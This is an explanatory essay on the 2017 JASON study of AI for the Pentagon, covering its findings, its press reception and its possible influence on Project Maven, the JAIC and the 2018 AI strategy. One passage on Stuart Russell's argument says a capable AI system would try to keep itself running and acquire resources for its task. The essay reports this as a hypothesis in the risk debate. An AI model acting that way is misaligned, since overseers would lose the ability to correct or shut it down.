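# The 2017 JASON report on artificial intelligence: its release, its reception and its influence on Pentagon AI policy

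## What the Pentagon asked JASON in 2016 and what JASON answered

JASON is an independent group of scientists, most of them academics, who write studies for US government agencies on request. JASON wrote *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) for the US Department of Defense (DoD). The report explains deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large sets of data, to readers with a technical background but no knowledge of computer science. JASON advised DoD to invest in the fast-moving parts of AI and work on making them dependable, but to spend little on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines that could perform any task a human might do.

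Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists publicized the study on 11 January 2017 in Secrecy News' *Artificial Intelligence "Jolted" by Success*. That April the Pentagon launched Project Maven, which applied machine learning to drone video. To judge whether JASON's advice influenced Maven, or the AI office and strategy that followed, one first needs to know what JASON advised.

### JASON and its sponsors

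About twenty atomic physicists set up JASON in January 1960 to advise the government on nuclear matters. By 2011, according to Finkbeiner's *JASON past, present, and future*, it had 30 to 40 members from many sciences, all with top-secret clearances. They met for six weeks every summer in La Jolla, California, to answer technical questions from five to ten government sponsors. Half to three-quarters of their studies were secret.

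JASON's existing members choose the new ones. When the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), then JASON's main funding channel, insisted that it admit three candidates of DARPA's choosing, JASON refused and lost the contract. Physics Today's *JASON Back in Business with New Defense Contract* (2002) reported that the Pentagon's research and engineering office took JASON on in May 2002. The same office, under a later name, commissioned the AI study.

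The MITRE Corporation, a non-profit company that runs research centers for federal agencies, handles JASON's contracts and administration. An official explained the mechanics to Aftergood (2019), in *Pentagon Cancels Contract for JASON Advisory Panel*. MITRE held a five-year umbrella contract with the Office of the Secretary of Defense, and any agency could commission a study by placing a task order under it. (The Pentagon let that contract lapse in 2019, though not for good.)

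The Pentagon and JASON's other clients are free to ignore its advice, as the watchdog group POGO noted in *JASON and the Bureaucrats*, but they sometimes follow it. Finkbeiner describes an army rail gun that the research and engineering office canceled after JASON found that shrinking it to fit a tank would take too many unlikely breakthroughs. Such clear cases are rare because JASON keeps no formal record of what becomes of its studies, and most of them go into secret programs.

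### The commission

The Pentagon had a particular reason to ask about AI in 2016. Robert Work, deputy secretary of defense from 2014 to 2017, was pressing for what he called a Third Offset Strategy. According to Gentile, Shurkin and colleagues (2021), in *A History of the Third Offset, 2014–2018*, it grew from the worry that China and Russia had modernized their forces while the United States was busy in Iraq and Afghanistan. Work wanted to restore the American lead through technology, as he believed the country had done twice before: with battlefield nuclear weapons in the 1950s and with precision-guided weapons from the 1970s. (Gentile and colleagues point out that the Warsaw Pact never invaded, so nobody can show that either of the earlier offsets would have worked.)

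This time the lead would come from AI and autonomy, combined with new ways of organizing and fighting. In a December 2015 speech, *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work*, Work (2015) said that advances in AI and autonomy would make "human-machine collaboration and combat teaming" a reality. He conceded that no one could scientifically prove that AI was at a turning point, a belief he took from members of the Defense Science Board.

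Stephen Welby had led the long-range research planning behind the strategy. By June 2016 he was Assistant Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering, the sponsor of the JASON study, and he gave its opening briefing. From that talk JASON recorded five elements of the Third Offset:

- learning systems for jobs that need faster-than-human reactions
- decisions that people and machines make together
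- machine assistance for people, especially in combat
- cooperation between crewed and uncrewed platforms
- networked autonomous weapons that keep working under cyber and electronic attack

The list is close to Work's "building blocks", which NDU Press (2016) published that autumn. JASON commented that AI as researchers already understood it would supply the technology for all five items, and that none depended on AGI.

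Seventeen people briefed JASON on 27 and 28 June and 6 July 2016. Nine came from universities, including Tom Dietterich, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, and Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who spoke on the prospects for general intelligence. Seven worked for the government, and one, Peter Norvig of Google, came from industry. JASON stated that the speakers bore no responsibility for its conclusions.

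JASON looked only at unclassified basic research, which the Pentagon budgets under the category "6.1". It received no briefing on any system that DoD was developing or had already funded as a formal program, so it could describe the technology and advise on research but had no basis for judging what the military was already building.

The statement of work shows that the sponsor was mainly interested in AGI. The sponsor wrote that robots and self-driving cars worked reasonably well in narrow, well-specified settings but poorly in the open and uncertain ones that matter to DoD. To build versatile machines, the sponsor wrote, "we must develop the science base for general machine intelligence". The sponsor then asked four questions, which JASON answered in an appendix.

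| The sponsor's question | JASON's answer |
|---|---|
| Have the breakthroughs arrived that would let a machine acquire and organize knowledge in a general way? | "Generally speaking, no." Progress was enormous but still went domain by domain. |
| Is there enough progress to create elements of general intelligence for reasoning, planning and problem-solving in large, uncertain, open settings? | Deep learning worked in some such settings, most notably self-driving vehicles in cities, but not because anyone had created elements of general intelligence. |
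| Is the neuroscience of social cognition far enough along to (a) build systems that users trust and (b) let machines represent users' goals, plans and perspective? | (a) No. (b) There was considerable potential, subject to the engineering weaknesses JASON described elsewhere. |
| Can people trust these agents to perform correctly, and can they verify and validate them, with enough built-in security and control? | Verification and validation were immature. DoD had a considerable opportunity to help turn AI into a true engineering discipline. |

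In its second answer, JASON said that machines for open, uncertain environments were starting to appear without AGI. This contradicted the sponsor's reasoning that such machines would require it.

### AI, AGI and two kinds of autonomy

JASON defined AI loosely, as the ability of machines to perform tasks that humans do with their brains. It treated AGI as a small research area within AI that aims for general cognitive ability, including the capacity to sustain long-term goals and intent. The area had a high profile among futurists and science fiction writers, out of proportion to its size or its success by then.

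JASON inferred that special-purpose methods keep solving tasks that seem to demand general intelligence, and it used board games as its main illustration. In 1997 a *New York Times* writer predicted that a computer victory over a human Go champion would be a sign that AI was becoming as good as the real thing. Google's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016 by combining deep networks with massive search and reinforcement learning (training by trial and score), but JASON did not see this as a breakthrough in general machine cognition.

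That inference makes it hard to draw a boundary between AI and AGI, as JASON admitted about computer vision, where it found no "clear, bright line" between what machines could do and what might still require AGI. One of its pictures showed a street musician with a bag for tips. No system of 2016 could discuss whether a passer-by was about to put money in the bag, but JASON thought it "by no means impossible" that deep learning would manage it with enough data on human behavior. JASON therefore distinguished AI from AGI much more clearly as fields of research than as sets of abilities.

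JASON made its remark on existential threats in this discussion, after describing growing public suspicion of AI, the open letter of January 2015 that Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk signed, and Musk's description of AI as "our biggest existential threat". It wrote that to most computer scientists such claims "seem at best uninformed". JASON attributed that view to computer scientists but gave its own reasons for it: the claims came from dire predictions about AGI, not from the directions in which research was moving fastest, and AGI showed no sign of a revolution to match the one in AI.

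For support, JASON cited the AI100 Study Panel, a group of prominent AI researchers, rather than a survey of computer scientists. The panel had found no cause for concern about an "imminent" threat to humankind and was looking ahead only to 2030. Its finding was therefore much weaker than a dismissal of the whole worry.

JASON made a similar distinction between two meanings of "autonomy". The first is freedom of will or action, the ability to set one's own goals, which people have and an AGI would have. The second is closer to "automatic" and means acting on a possibly complex set of rules and sensor readings. Existing weapons had only the second kind. JASON's examples included an uncrewed jet that could land on an aircraft carrier and a South Korean sentry robot that could demand a password and shoot anyone who failed to give it. JASON said these were "not even a small step" toward the first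 kind, and warned that DoD might add to the public's confusion by using the term "autonomous weapons". An automatic gun can still shoot the wrong person, and JASON treated that sort of danger as an engineering problem.

### Why JASON thought deep learning weak on the "ilities"

JASON judged deep learning weak on what engineers call the "ilities", such as reliability, maintainability, accountability and verifiability. It called this weakness a potential roadblock to military use, especially in lethal systems.

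JASON judged the maturity of deep learning using a scheme from the software engineer Mary Shaw, who in 1990 described how a discipline grows from craft, through commercial production by trial and error, into professional engineering with a science behind it. JASON placed deep learning early in the middle stage. Much of the software industry had since reached the final stage, but JASON doubted that deep learning could follow so easily. The obstacle was the millions or billions of parameters that a network learns in training, rather than the program code, which people can write and maintain like any other code. The parameters' values depend on the data, the order in which the data arrive and the training method, so two networks trained differently for the same job will probably disagree on unusual cases. Nobody can read the parameters and see how the network works, or know how it will respond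 to every possible input.

JASON's example came from a 2015 paper by Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy. A color image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels consists of three million numbers, so it can be treated as one point in a space of three million dimensions. Training divides that kind of space into regions, one for each animal. The researchers started with a photograph that a network labeled a panda with 57.7% confidence, and calculated the direction that led most directly from that point to the gibbon region. Displayed as a picture, this direction looks like static. They multiplied it by 0.007 and added it to the photograph. People see the same panda in the result, but the network labeled it a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

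The arithmetic of a single artificial neuron gives some idea of how so slight a change can do this. A neuron multiplies each input by a learned weight and adds up the results:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

If every input changes by 0.007 in whichever direction raises the sum z, then z rises by 0.007 times the combined size of the weights. With three million inputs and weights averaging 0.01 in size, z rises by 210, although no single pixel has changed visibly.

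JASON concluded that the network will always get the answer wrong in some pockets of spaces this large. Some commercial products could tolerate these errors, but military systems probably could not, because their mistakes have more serious consequences.

The panda example shows that such errors exist and that someone who looks for them can find them. JASON had less evidence for its larger claim, that the very nature of these networks may keep them from becoming properly engineered products, and worded it as a possibility. It also saw a partial solution in making the network one component of a larger system whose other parts supervise it.

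### Military use and the self-driving car

JASON applied the same caution to DoD's own needs in a short chapter. It wrote that meeting 80% of a need is sometimes enough for a commercial product, but that many military uses require the other 20% as well. Some errors are far worse than others, and commercial experience suggested that developers rarely foresee all the bad ones. Testers would therefore have to look for unexpected behavior as well as check that a system meets its requirements.

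The study is inconsistent about self-driving vehicles. JASON wrote in its summary that they "are now limited less by technology than by policy", and it repeated the point in the chapter on deep learning. But in the military chapter it used autonomous ground vehicles as its example of how hard the transition might be. It expected at least a decade of challenging work and thought some form of driver assistance more likely than full autonomy. It imagined a convoy in which only the first truck has a driver, then asked what happens when the traffic light changes halfway through, or when the driver makes a mistake and the whole column has to reverse.

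JASON based the decade on civilian experience, and wrote that after millions of hours on the road civilian cars were "only now becoming acceptable in benign environments", so the harsher conditions of military driving probably do not explain the difference. The military chapter, which covers snow, missing lane markings and windblown garbage cans, is the more careful of the two accounts.

### Findings and recommendations

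JASON made eleven findings. It expected AI to be integral to most future DoD systems, so it said the department needed a strong basic-research portfolio and program officers who knew the field well enough to make it a "smart buyer". JASON considered AGI at most a small part of AI's relevance to defense, even though AI's successes kept shifting the boundary between AI and AGI. It saw augmenting human performance as a key application of AI, and a nearer-term one than AGI.

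JASON found that deep networks had passed typical human performance on tasks such as face recognition but generally needed large labeled data sets. Statistical models that need far less data remained fruitful, and hybrids of the two showed great promise. Graphics processors were good enough for training, though special-purpose chips might run trained networks more efficiently. JASON also warned that the "ilities", such as reliability, were immature, that cutting-edge research was increasingly affordable only for large organizations, and that most models would need periodic retraining.

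The six recommendations, addressed to DoD's senior leadership, were these:

1. Follow the fastest-moving areas of AI with knowledgeable staff, and invest in them through basic research, without limiting this to deep learning.
2. Support the growth of AI engineering as a discipline, with particular attention to the "ilities".
3. Keep spending on AGI modest, and give significant support to AI that augments human abilities.
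4. Support the curation and labeling of DoD's own mission data for research, and save operational data for that purpose wherever possible.
5. Provide central resources, including labeled data sets and large-scale computing for training, to researchers inside and outside the department.
6. Survey military uses of embedded devices (computers built into other equipment) for breakthrough applications of AI, and consider investing in special-purpose chips if any turn up.

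JASON attached no budget, deadline or new office to any of these recommendations. It made none about procurement, although it had found that the Pentagon's acquisition process would have to allow for models that need regular retraining.

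## How the report became public in January 2017 and how it was received

### Aftergood and the release

The Federation of American Scientists is a research and advocacy group that veterans of the atomic bomb project founded in 1945. Steven Aftergood directed its Project on Government Secrecy and wrote the project's newsletter, Secrecy News. The project set out to challenge excessive secrecy and promote public oversight, according to Secrecy News' *April 2019 Archive* (2019). The federation also keeps a public collection of JASON studies and estimates in its index, *JASON Defense Advisory Panel Reports*, that about half of all JASON reports are unclassified.

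The AI study was one of these. Its cover is marked "Distribution authorized for Public Release", and the government form behind the cover lists it as unclassified, so nobody had to leak it. On 11 January 2017 Secrecy News summarized the study and linked to a copy on the federation's website. Aftergood did not explain how he had obtained it. The Defense Technical Information Center, the Pentagon's archive of research reports, also has a copy but gives no posting date, so it is unclear whether the Pentagon or Aftergood put the study online first.

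Unclassified JASON reports can still be hard to get, because the agency that commissioned one may refuse to release it. In 2009 JASON finished a study of the Pentagon's basic research and found important parts of the program "broken". The report was marked "for official use only", and when the Federation of American Scientists requested it under the Freedom of Information Act, the Pentagon withheld most of it as "deliberative", according to the federation's *JASON: Basic Research at the Pentagon is "Broken"* (2010). Aftergood appealed, and on 13 May 2010 he received a letter granting the appeal, according to O'Reilly's *Government-Funded Research*. The Pentagon released the whole study with a cover memorandum from Alan Shaffer of its research and engineering office. Shaffer called the study "one perspective" among several and wrote that it was not based on a comprehensive set of data.

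Aftergood had less luck with the Department of Agriculture, for which JASON wrote a study of crop forecasting methods, *New Techniques for Evaluating Crop Production*, in 2016. He asked for it in August 2018. In a letter of 27 March 2019, USDA (2019) refused to release any of its 133 pages. American law lets agencies withhold advice that they receive before making a decision, and an agency may treat the advice of consultants it has hired as its own internal advice. USDA argued that disclosure would inhibit frank discussion and might confuse the public about its policies. (The federation has since added the crop study to its collection.)

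Other agencies also withheld JASON reports. Aftergood (2019) reported in May that DARPA had rejected his appeal for an unclassified 2016 JASON report called "Counterspace", on the grounds that the report was deliberative and contained information under arms export controls. When someone requested a 2018 JASON study of satellite performance written for the National Reconnaissance Office, the government responded by classifying it.

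The AI study was also advice that an agency had requested from outside consultants before deciding what research to fund. The Pentagon could probably have withheld it on the same grounds as the Department of Agriculture, but gave up that option when it cleared the study for release.

### From the "ilities" to existential threats

Aftergood's notice was mostly about engineering. He wrote that a major obstacle for DoD was the difficulty of showing that AI applications are safe and reliable. He quoted at length from JASON's passages on the "ilities" and on the risks of using AI in lethal systems, and he also quoted its complaint about the word "autonomy". Near the end he mentioned that the Pentagon had that week announced a demonstration of "autonomous" micro-drones (the quotation marks are his).

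He covered the distinction between AI and AGI but did not quote the remark that claims of existential threat seem "at best uninformed". He wrote that sentient machines were still far over the horizon and "may be permanently in the realm of fiction", which went further than JASON's statement that it saw no present signs of a revolution in AGI.

About a week later, *Elite Scientists Have Told the Pentagon That AI Won't Threaten Humanity* (2017), an article on Vice's technology site Motherboard, made the remark its main story. It credited Aftergood with reporting the study first. The headline attributed a prediction about the future of humanity to JASON, whereas JASON had described how certain claims look to most computer scientists.

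Motherboard's opening sentence also wrongly gave "drones seen by the public as killer robots" as an example of a supposed existential threat. JASON mentioned drones in a separate paragraph, where it complained that the public confuses aircraft under full human control with imagined robots that nobody controls. It did not suggest that anyone thought drones might wipe out humanity.

By 20 January Slashdot, a site where readers submit and discuss technology news, had reproduced the headline and opening paragraphs in *Elite Scientists Have Told the Pentagon That AI Won't Threaten Humanity* (2017). The Verge, another technology site, published *Scientists advising the US military say fears of an AI existential threat are 'uninformed'* (2017) the same day. That headline is closer to the original, though it too attributes the opinion to JASON, and it drops the words "seem at best". The Verge quoted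 JASON's full sentence in its first paragraph, so an attentive reader could see whose opinion it was. Further down, it described the study as "scathing" about AI's ability to run military systems in the manner of Skynet, the computer in the *Terminator* films, but JASON's chapter on military use discusses no such system.

Motherboard and The Verge both reported that JASON wanted DoD to use AI to augment people, and Motherboard also warned that JASON had seen only unclassified research. Neither mentioned the "ilities", to which Aftergood had devoted much of his notice.

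Some Slashdot readers raised the problem of reliability on their own. In one of the highest-rated comments, a reader dismissed the idea of robot overlords and argued that the danger of an armed AI was that it might mistake a friend for an enemy because of the color of his clothes. The same reader later imagined a drone that was trained in the Middle East to pick out people with covered faces and then attacked Americans wearing balaclavas in winter. JASON had warned more generally in its military chapter that training data may not represent the real world well enough.

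Motherboard also asked how the study would affect policy. On 23 January it added a statement from a DoD spokesperson, who said that the department uses JASON's technical insights to complement its own assessments. The spokesperson said that officials read all JASON reports and consider them carefully when deciding on investments in research and future programs. These comments were about JASON reports in general, and the spokesperson did not give an opinion on AI or commit the department to any of the six recommendations.

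Aftergood told Motherboard that JASON reports "do not set policy or determine DoD choices" but are "highly valued, very informative and often influential". He described them as a "reality check" that helps officials distinguish what is real from what is merely possible. As evidence of their value, he said that JASON writes them only because DoD asks for them and is willing to pay. This is good evidence that the Pentagon wanted the advice, but weaker evidence that it followed the advice.

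### Replies from critics and supporters

Andrew Owen Martin, secretary of the AISB, a British society for the study of AI, told Motherboard that he agreed with JASON, but he took a much stronger position. He said that AI researchers had two main methods, and that anything interesting in human experience was too poorly defined for either. He therefore saw no reason to assume that these methods would ever achieve what human learning can. He called AGI "not even possible" and compared hoping to build it to hoping to dig a tunnel to the moon.

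JASON's findings count against this argument. Nobody can satisfactorily define a face, yet JASON reported that deep networks, which learn from examples rather than definitions, had passed typical human performance at recognizing faces. JASON also expected AI's successes to keep shifting the boundary between AI and AGI. Martin supported JASON's conclusion about existential threats with a premise that JASON did not share.

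Max Tegmark, a cosmologist, agreed with less of the report. He had co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which works on risks to humanity's future and had published the January 2015 open letter that JASON cited. Tegmark accepted that existential threats were unlikely in the near term, but he called the imminent issue of autonomous weapons "crucial". He wanted an international treaty to prevent an arms race in such weapons because he expected them to spread and to empower terrorists. JASON's doubts about AGI do not weaken this argument, which does not depend on AGI. JASON was writing about basic research and made no recommendation on arms control.

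The Verge objected to the distinction between "autonomous" and "automatic" that Aftergood had found useful. Using JASON's example of a South Korean sentry gun, it argued that a person standing in front of the gun would hardly care whether the machine has free will or follows a complicated set of rules. The Verge thought it more important that "responsibility has been transferred from human to machine".

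The objection is fair but limited. JASON used the distinction to show that existing weapons are not a step toward AGI, and the harm done by the sentry gun does not refute that. But calling a weapon merely automatic does not establish who is responsible for the people it kills. JASON raised this issue elsewhere in the study, listing accountability among the "ilities" and warning about liability in lethal systems. The Verge did not cover that part, which partly supports its objection.

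The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a California non-profit that studies the risks of AI more intelligent than people. Its February 2017 newsletter, which the Future of Life Institute also published, gave the study only one item in a list of links. Just above it, MIRI quoted the World Economic Forum's report on global risks for 2017, which suggested that it may be "prudent – or even morally obligatory" to consider how to avoid existential threats from a self-improving AGI. MIRI introduced JASON's view with "On the other hand", quoted it accurately and added no rebuttal.

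Other items in the newsletter fit poorly with JASON's picture of the field. A number of leading AI researchers had signed the Asilomar AI Principles, which came out of a Future of Life Institute conference and included cautions about superintelligent AI. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, the Google company behind AlphaGo, sat on a panel about superintelligence at the conference. MIRI also saw signs that AGI was becoming a more fashionable goal, including a proposal from Facebook's AI laboratory for measuring progress toward it.

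### What computer scientists thought

The study itself contains a hint that the worry was not confined to outsiders. When JASON introduced the claims that it considered uninformed, it quoted Hawking, a physicist, and Musk, an entrepreneur. But the Pentagon's statement of work, which JASON reprinted in an appendix, says of the same open letter that "many leading AI researchers" had expressed concern about potential pitfalls. (The pitfalls in the letter were not all existential, so this does not contradict JASON outright.)

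Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a standard AI textbook and had briefed JASON, was one such researcher. In November 2016, two months before the study came out, he and Dafoe defended the concern in MIT Technology Review, in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (Dafoe and Russell, 2016). They were answering another AI researcher, Oren Etzioni, who had argued in the same publication that few experts see AI as a threat to humanity.

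Etzioni had asked AI researchers when they expected superintelligence, and 67.5% had chosen "more than 25 years". He treated anything beyond 25 years as past the foreseeable horizon and concluded that these researchers did not see a threat. Russell, who had given that answer, protested that Etzioni had misread it. He and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, pointed out that Etzioni had not asked about threats. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had asked about them in a survey of the 100 most cited AI researchers, and more than half of those who replied saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be bad or extremely bad for humanity. Etzioni replied that he and his critics agreed that data was needed and that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work, but that they still differed on many details.

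Dafoe and Russell mainly argued that people can worry about superintelligent AI without believing it is close. They recalled that in September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed energy from atoms as "moonshine", less than a day before Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. One example cannot show that AGI will arrive, or when. But their argument applies to JASON as well as to Etzioni, since JASON dismissed the threat because AGI was a small field and the fastest-moving research was not directed at it. Those are good reasons for DoD to spend little on AGI, but they give little support for calling the worry uninformed.

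Russell's own argument is about objectives and doesn't assume that the machine is conscious or malevolent. If a system's objective depends on only some of the variables it controls, the system will often push the others to extreme values, because nothing in the objective discourages this. A machine told only to maximize a factory's output, for instance, would increase pollution by any amount to raise output slightly. Russell added that a sufficiently capable system would try to keep itself running and acquire resources, since both would help it with its task.

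Katja Grace and John Salvatier put this argument to machine-learning researchers in 2016, the year of JASON's study. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) reports that two-thirds of respondents thought the argument pointed to at least a moderately important problem, and a third thought the problem was at least as valuable to work on as others in AI. Nearly half wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, while 11% thought its priority was already too high.

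The survey also asked researchers to suppose that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% among five possible effects on humanity. The median researcher gave 5% to "extremely bad", for which the survey's example was human extinction. The typical respondent therefore thought catastrophe unlikely, which was close to JASON's view. But someone who gives such an outcome a one-in-twenty chance can hardly regard the people who raise it as uninformed.

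The survey also asked how far people's concerns about AI risk came from misunderstanding AI research, and the answers give JASON's remark more support. Of the 74 respondents who described the misunderstandings they considered most important, 13 gave the most common answer, that people underestimate how far away AGI is at the current rate of progress. Another 11 named the belief that AI will control people or come into conflict with them, and seven thought people were too influenced by fiction. Only two said the public thinks strong AI is further off than it is. Many researchers therefore thought the public was misinformed about AI, but they also took Russell's problem seriously.

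There are reasons to treat the numbers with some caution. Respondents' forecasts changed greatly with the wording. The median respondent gave an even chance that machines could do every task within 40 years, but gave the same chance of full automation of labor only within 90, although the first should imply the second. Grace acknowledged that the 5% might reflect people's trouble with small probabilities. Respondents also read Russell's argument in his own words before rating it, and Dafoe, Russell's co-author in MIT Technology Review, had helped with the survey. Machine-learning researchers are only some of the "computer scientists" to whom JASON referred, though they are the ones best placed to know where AI research was going, which was the basis of JASON's complaint.

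In July 2017, six months after the JASON report became public, Harvard's Belfer Center published *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, which Gregory Allen and Taniel Chan had written for the director of IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence agencies. The Washington Times (2017) reported that August on its "alarming warning" that AI could spin out of control. Allen and Chan had been more guarded, writing that "speculative but plausible hypotheses" suggest that general AI, and especially superintelligence, may pose an existential threat to humanity. The findings of the two studies are easier to reconcile than their press coverage, because JASON had found no sign that AGI was on its way, and Allen and Chan were considering what it might do if it came.

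## Project Maven, the Joint AI Center and the 2018 strategy: did the report shape them?

Between April 2017 and February 2019 the Pentagon started Project Maven, set up the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) and published a summary of its first AI strategy. Each overlaps with something JASON recommended. But neither the Maven memorandum nor the strategy summary mentions JASON, and other advisers had given the Pentagon most of the overlapping ideas before the JASON report came out. JASON may have had more effect on research funding, the main subject of its advice, though such an effect would be hard to detect.

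### Project Maven

Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense who had championed the Third Offset Strategy, created Project Maven on 26 April 2017. He opened his memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), by writing that "numerous studies" had made clear that the department must make better use of AI and machine learning to keep its advantage over increasingly capable adversaries. He did not name the studies.

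Maven's first task was to handle drone video from the campaign against Islamic State (ISIS). The Department of Defense later said that incoming data, including millions of hours of video, increasingly overwhelmed its workforce. Work wanted software that could find and classify objects in the video and alert analysts to them. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran the project, said it would at first focus on 38 classes of objects.

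Work told the team to organize the labeling of data, develop or buy algorithms, and find the computing power the algorithms needed. The team was then to build the results into existing military programs in 90-day "sprints". He put the under secretary of defense for intelligence in charge and asked for monthly reports, the first due five days after he signed the memorandum. Maven started with only six members, but the military was soon using its technology against ISIS, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, which noted that most defense programs take years or decades to reach the battlefield.

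### The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center

Patrick Shanahan, who succeeded Work as deputy secretary, ordered the JAIC's creation in a memorandum of 27 June 2018. He placed it under the Pentagon's chief information officer, Dana Deasy. Covington's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2018) quotes the JAIC's "overarching goal", which was to deliver AI faster, extend its effects across the department and coordinate the department's AI work. Shanahan's stated reason was that AI was "a Department priority".

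The JAIC was to launch a series of large projects called National Mission Initiatives within 90 days and to take over Maven, according to Military Times' *DoD stands up its artificial intelligence hub* (2018). Breaking Defense's *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center Created Under DoD CIO* (2018) reported that the center would also oversee nearly all the AI work of the armed services and defense agencies, although they kept control of projects under $15 million. Shanahan wanted the center to give the whole department shared standards, tools, data and expertise.

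Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan (no relation) directed Maven from the intelligence office before becoming the JAIC's director around the beginning of 2019. That March, Shanahan (2019) told a Senate subcommittee that Maven had been the department's "pathfinder project" for bringing AI into intelligence collection.

### The 2018 strategy

Patrick Shanahan also approved a classified AI strategy in June 2018, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon unveils strategy for military adoption of artificial intelligence* (2019). The Department of Defense released a 17-page public summary on 12 February 2019 and made the JAIC the focal point for carrying out the strategy.

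The 2018 strategy's main instruction was to adopt AI faster. DoD proposed to start with uses such as analyzing images, predicting when aircraft parts will fail and automating repetitive office work. It gave priority to systems that would relieve its personnel of tedious mental or physical tasks, and wrote that it would use AI to "empower, not replace" those who serve. It also promised to train and recruit AI specialists, fund long-term academic research and write ethical principles for military AI.

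DoD gave competition as the main reason for hurrying. It wrote that Chinese and Russian investment in military AI threatened to erode American advantages, and that without AI the United States would be left with "legacy systems irrelevant to the defense of our people". Axios' *The Pentagon's alluring AI pitch to Silicon Valley* (2019) contrasted this language with President Trump's executive order on AI, which had come out a day earlier and did not name China. DoD may have had a different reason for publishing a summary. The Center for Public Integrity's *Pentagon spells out its rationale for embracing artificial intelligence* described the release as an apparent response to two opposite criticisms, that DoD was too careless about the risks of AI in weapons and that it was too timid in the face of its rivals.

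### JASON's recommendations compared with the three measures

The table splits JASON's third recommendation in two, because the Pentagon's measures match only half of it.

| JASON's advice | Candidate for a match | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Follow and fund the fastest-moving areas of AI, using expert staff and basic research | Academic funding and training (the strategy) | Partly. DoD promised academics longer-term, stable funding but did not single out basic research. |
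| 2. Develop AI engineering and the "ilities" | Testing (the strategy) | Well. DoD promised research on reliable, secure AI and new methods of testing, verification and validation. |
| 3a. Keep spending on AGI modest | None | No match. The strategy summary does not mention AGI. |
| 3b. Support AI that augments human abilities | Support for human decisions (the strategy) | Well. DoD gave priority to such systems, and Maven was an early example. |
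| 4. Label mission data for research and save operational data | Military data (Maven) | Partly. Maven labeled data to get software into use quickly, while JASON wanted data for researchers. |
| 5. Give researchers inside and outside DoD central data sets and computing | Shared data and computing (JAIC) | Partly. The JAIC's shared data, tools and cloud services were mainly for teams putting AI to use. |
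| 6. Survey uses of embedded devices and consider special-purpose chips | None | No match. DoD planned "edge" services, meaning computing close to the user, but no such survey or investment in chips. |

The two good matches are weak evidence of influence, because almost any adviser would recommend that military AI be reliable and help the people who use it. JASON probably got the idea of human augmentation from the Pentagon. Robert Work was already promoting it in 2015, and Stephen Welby raised it in the sponsor's opening briefing.

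Advice that only JASON gave would be better evidence of influence, but little of it appears in the three measures. JASON modeled its fifth recommendation on MOSIS, a service that lets researchers share the cost of manufacturing experimental chips. DoD offered to contribute data to open-source projects and to partnerships with universities and companies, but it did not offer outside researchers a computing service modeled on MOSIS. JASON had also warned that the term "autonomous weapons" might confuse the public. DoD still referred to "autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems" in the strategy summary, although it was describing a 2012 directive.

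### Testing for direct influence

JASON's report could have been one of the "numerous studies" Work had in mind, since JASON finished it more than three months before he signed the memorandum. JASON had found that AI would be integral to most future DoD systems. But Work cited the studies for a claim about keeping ahead of adversaries, which was not among JASON's findings or recommendations.

The JASON study and Maven also belonged to different parts of the Pentagon. JASON advised the research and engineering office on basic research, while Maven belonged to the intelligence office and was supposed to put working software into military programs within months. Work gave seats on Maven's steering group to the intelligence office, the Joint Staff, the armed services and the department's lawyers, but did not name the research and engineering office. The memorandum does not list that office separately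 among its recipients either, although the under secretary who supervised the office received a copy.

One passage in JASON's chapter on military use resembles Maven. It uses automatic target recognition to illustrate the advantages of machine learning. Engineers had once measured models of each target and coded the results by hand, whereas a learning system could work from many pictures of targets and non-targets and be retrained when new targets appeared. JASON added that DoD could start with public image-recognition networks and retrain only their top few layers, and it warned that systems in use might have to change quickly. An official planning Maven could have found this useful. But JASON presented these methods as existing technology, and its recommendations mention neither drone video nor intelligence analysts.

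In 2019, Jack Shanahan told the Senate on behalf of the Department of Defense (DoD) that the AI strategy was an annex to the National Defense Strategy, which sets out the department's overall priorities. The public summary of the AI strategy does not name JASON, but this is not conclusive because the classified version may contain references that DoD left out of the summary.

Citations of the JASON report in studies written for Congress would not settle the question either. *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (Hoadley and Lucas, 2018) surveyed military AI for the Congressional Research Service. RAND's *The Department of Defense's Posture for Artificial Intelligence* summarized a study that Congress and the JAIC's director had requested. Analysts might cite JASON for its explanation of deep learning, but that would show only that they had read it. RAND also began its study after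 the Pentagon had created Maven and the JAIC and approved the strategy.

### Other explanations

The Defense Science Board (2016), a committee of outside experts that advises the secretary of defense, had already examined many of the same issues in a study of autonomy. The board finished gathering information in August 2015, and the Pentagon cleared the study for publication on 1 June 2016, almost four weeks before JASON heard its first briefing. Work had briefed the board in March 2015, and his belief in an AI turning point came from its members.

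The board's study anticipated parts of the later measures. The board found that analysts "still manually review" surveillance video, most of which contained little of interest. It proposed that DARPA spend $80 million over three years on software to pick out the important parts, and advised DoD to keep the data for retraining. It also called the department's testing methods inadequate for software that learns, which nobody can test exhaustively. It wanted testing to continue throughout a system's life, and asked the deputy secretary to create a senior committee to oversee autonomous systems.

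Work's memorandum is closer to the board's study in tone as well. The board concluded that DoD "must accelerate its exploitation of autonomy", partly to remain ahead of adversaries, and Work wrote that the department needed to "move much faster". But he did not follow the board's plan exactly. The board wanted DARPA and the Air Force to put the video software aboard aircraft so the aircraft would have less data to transmit, while Work gave the job to the intelligence office and told it to start with video analysis.

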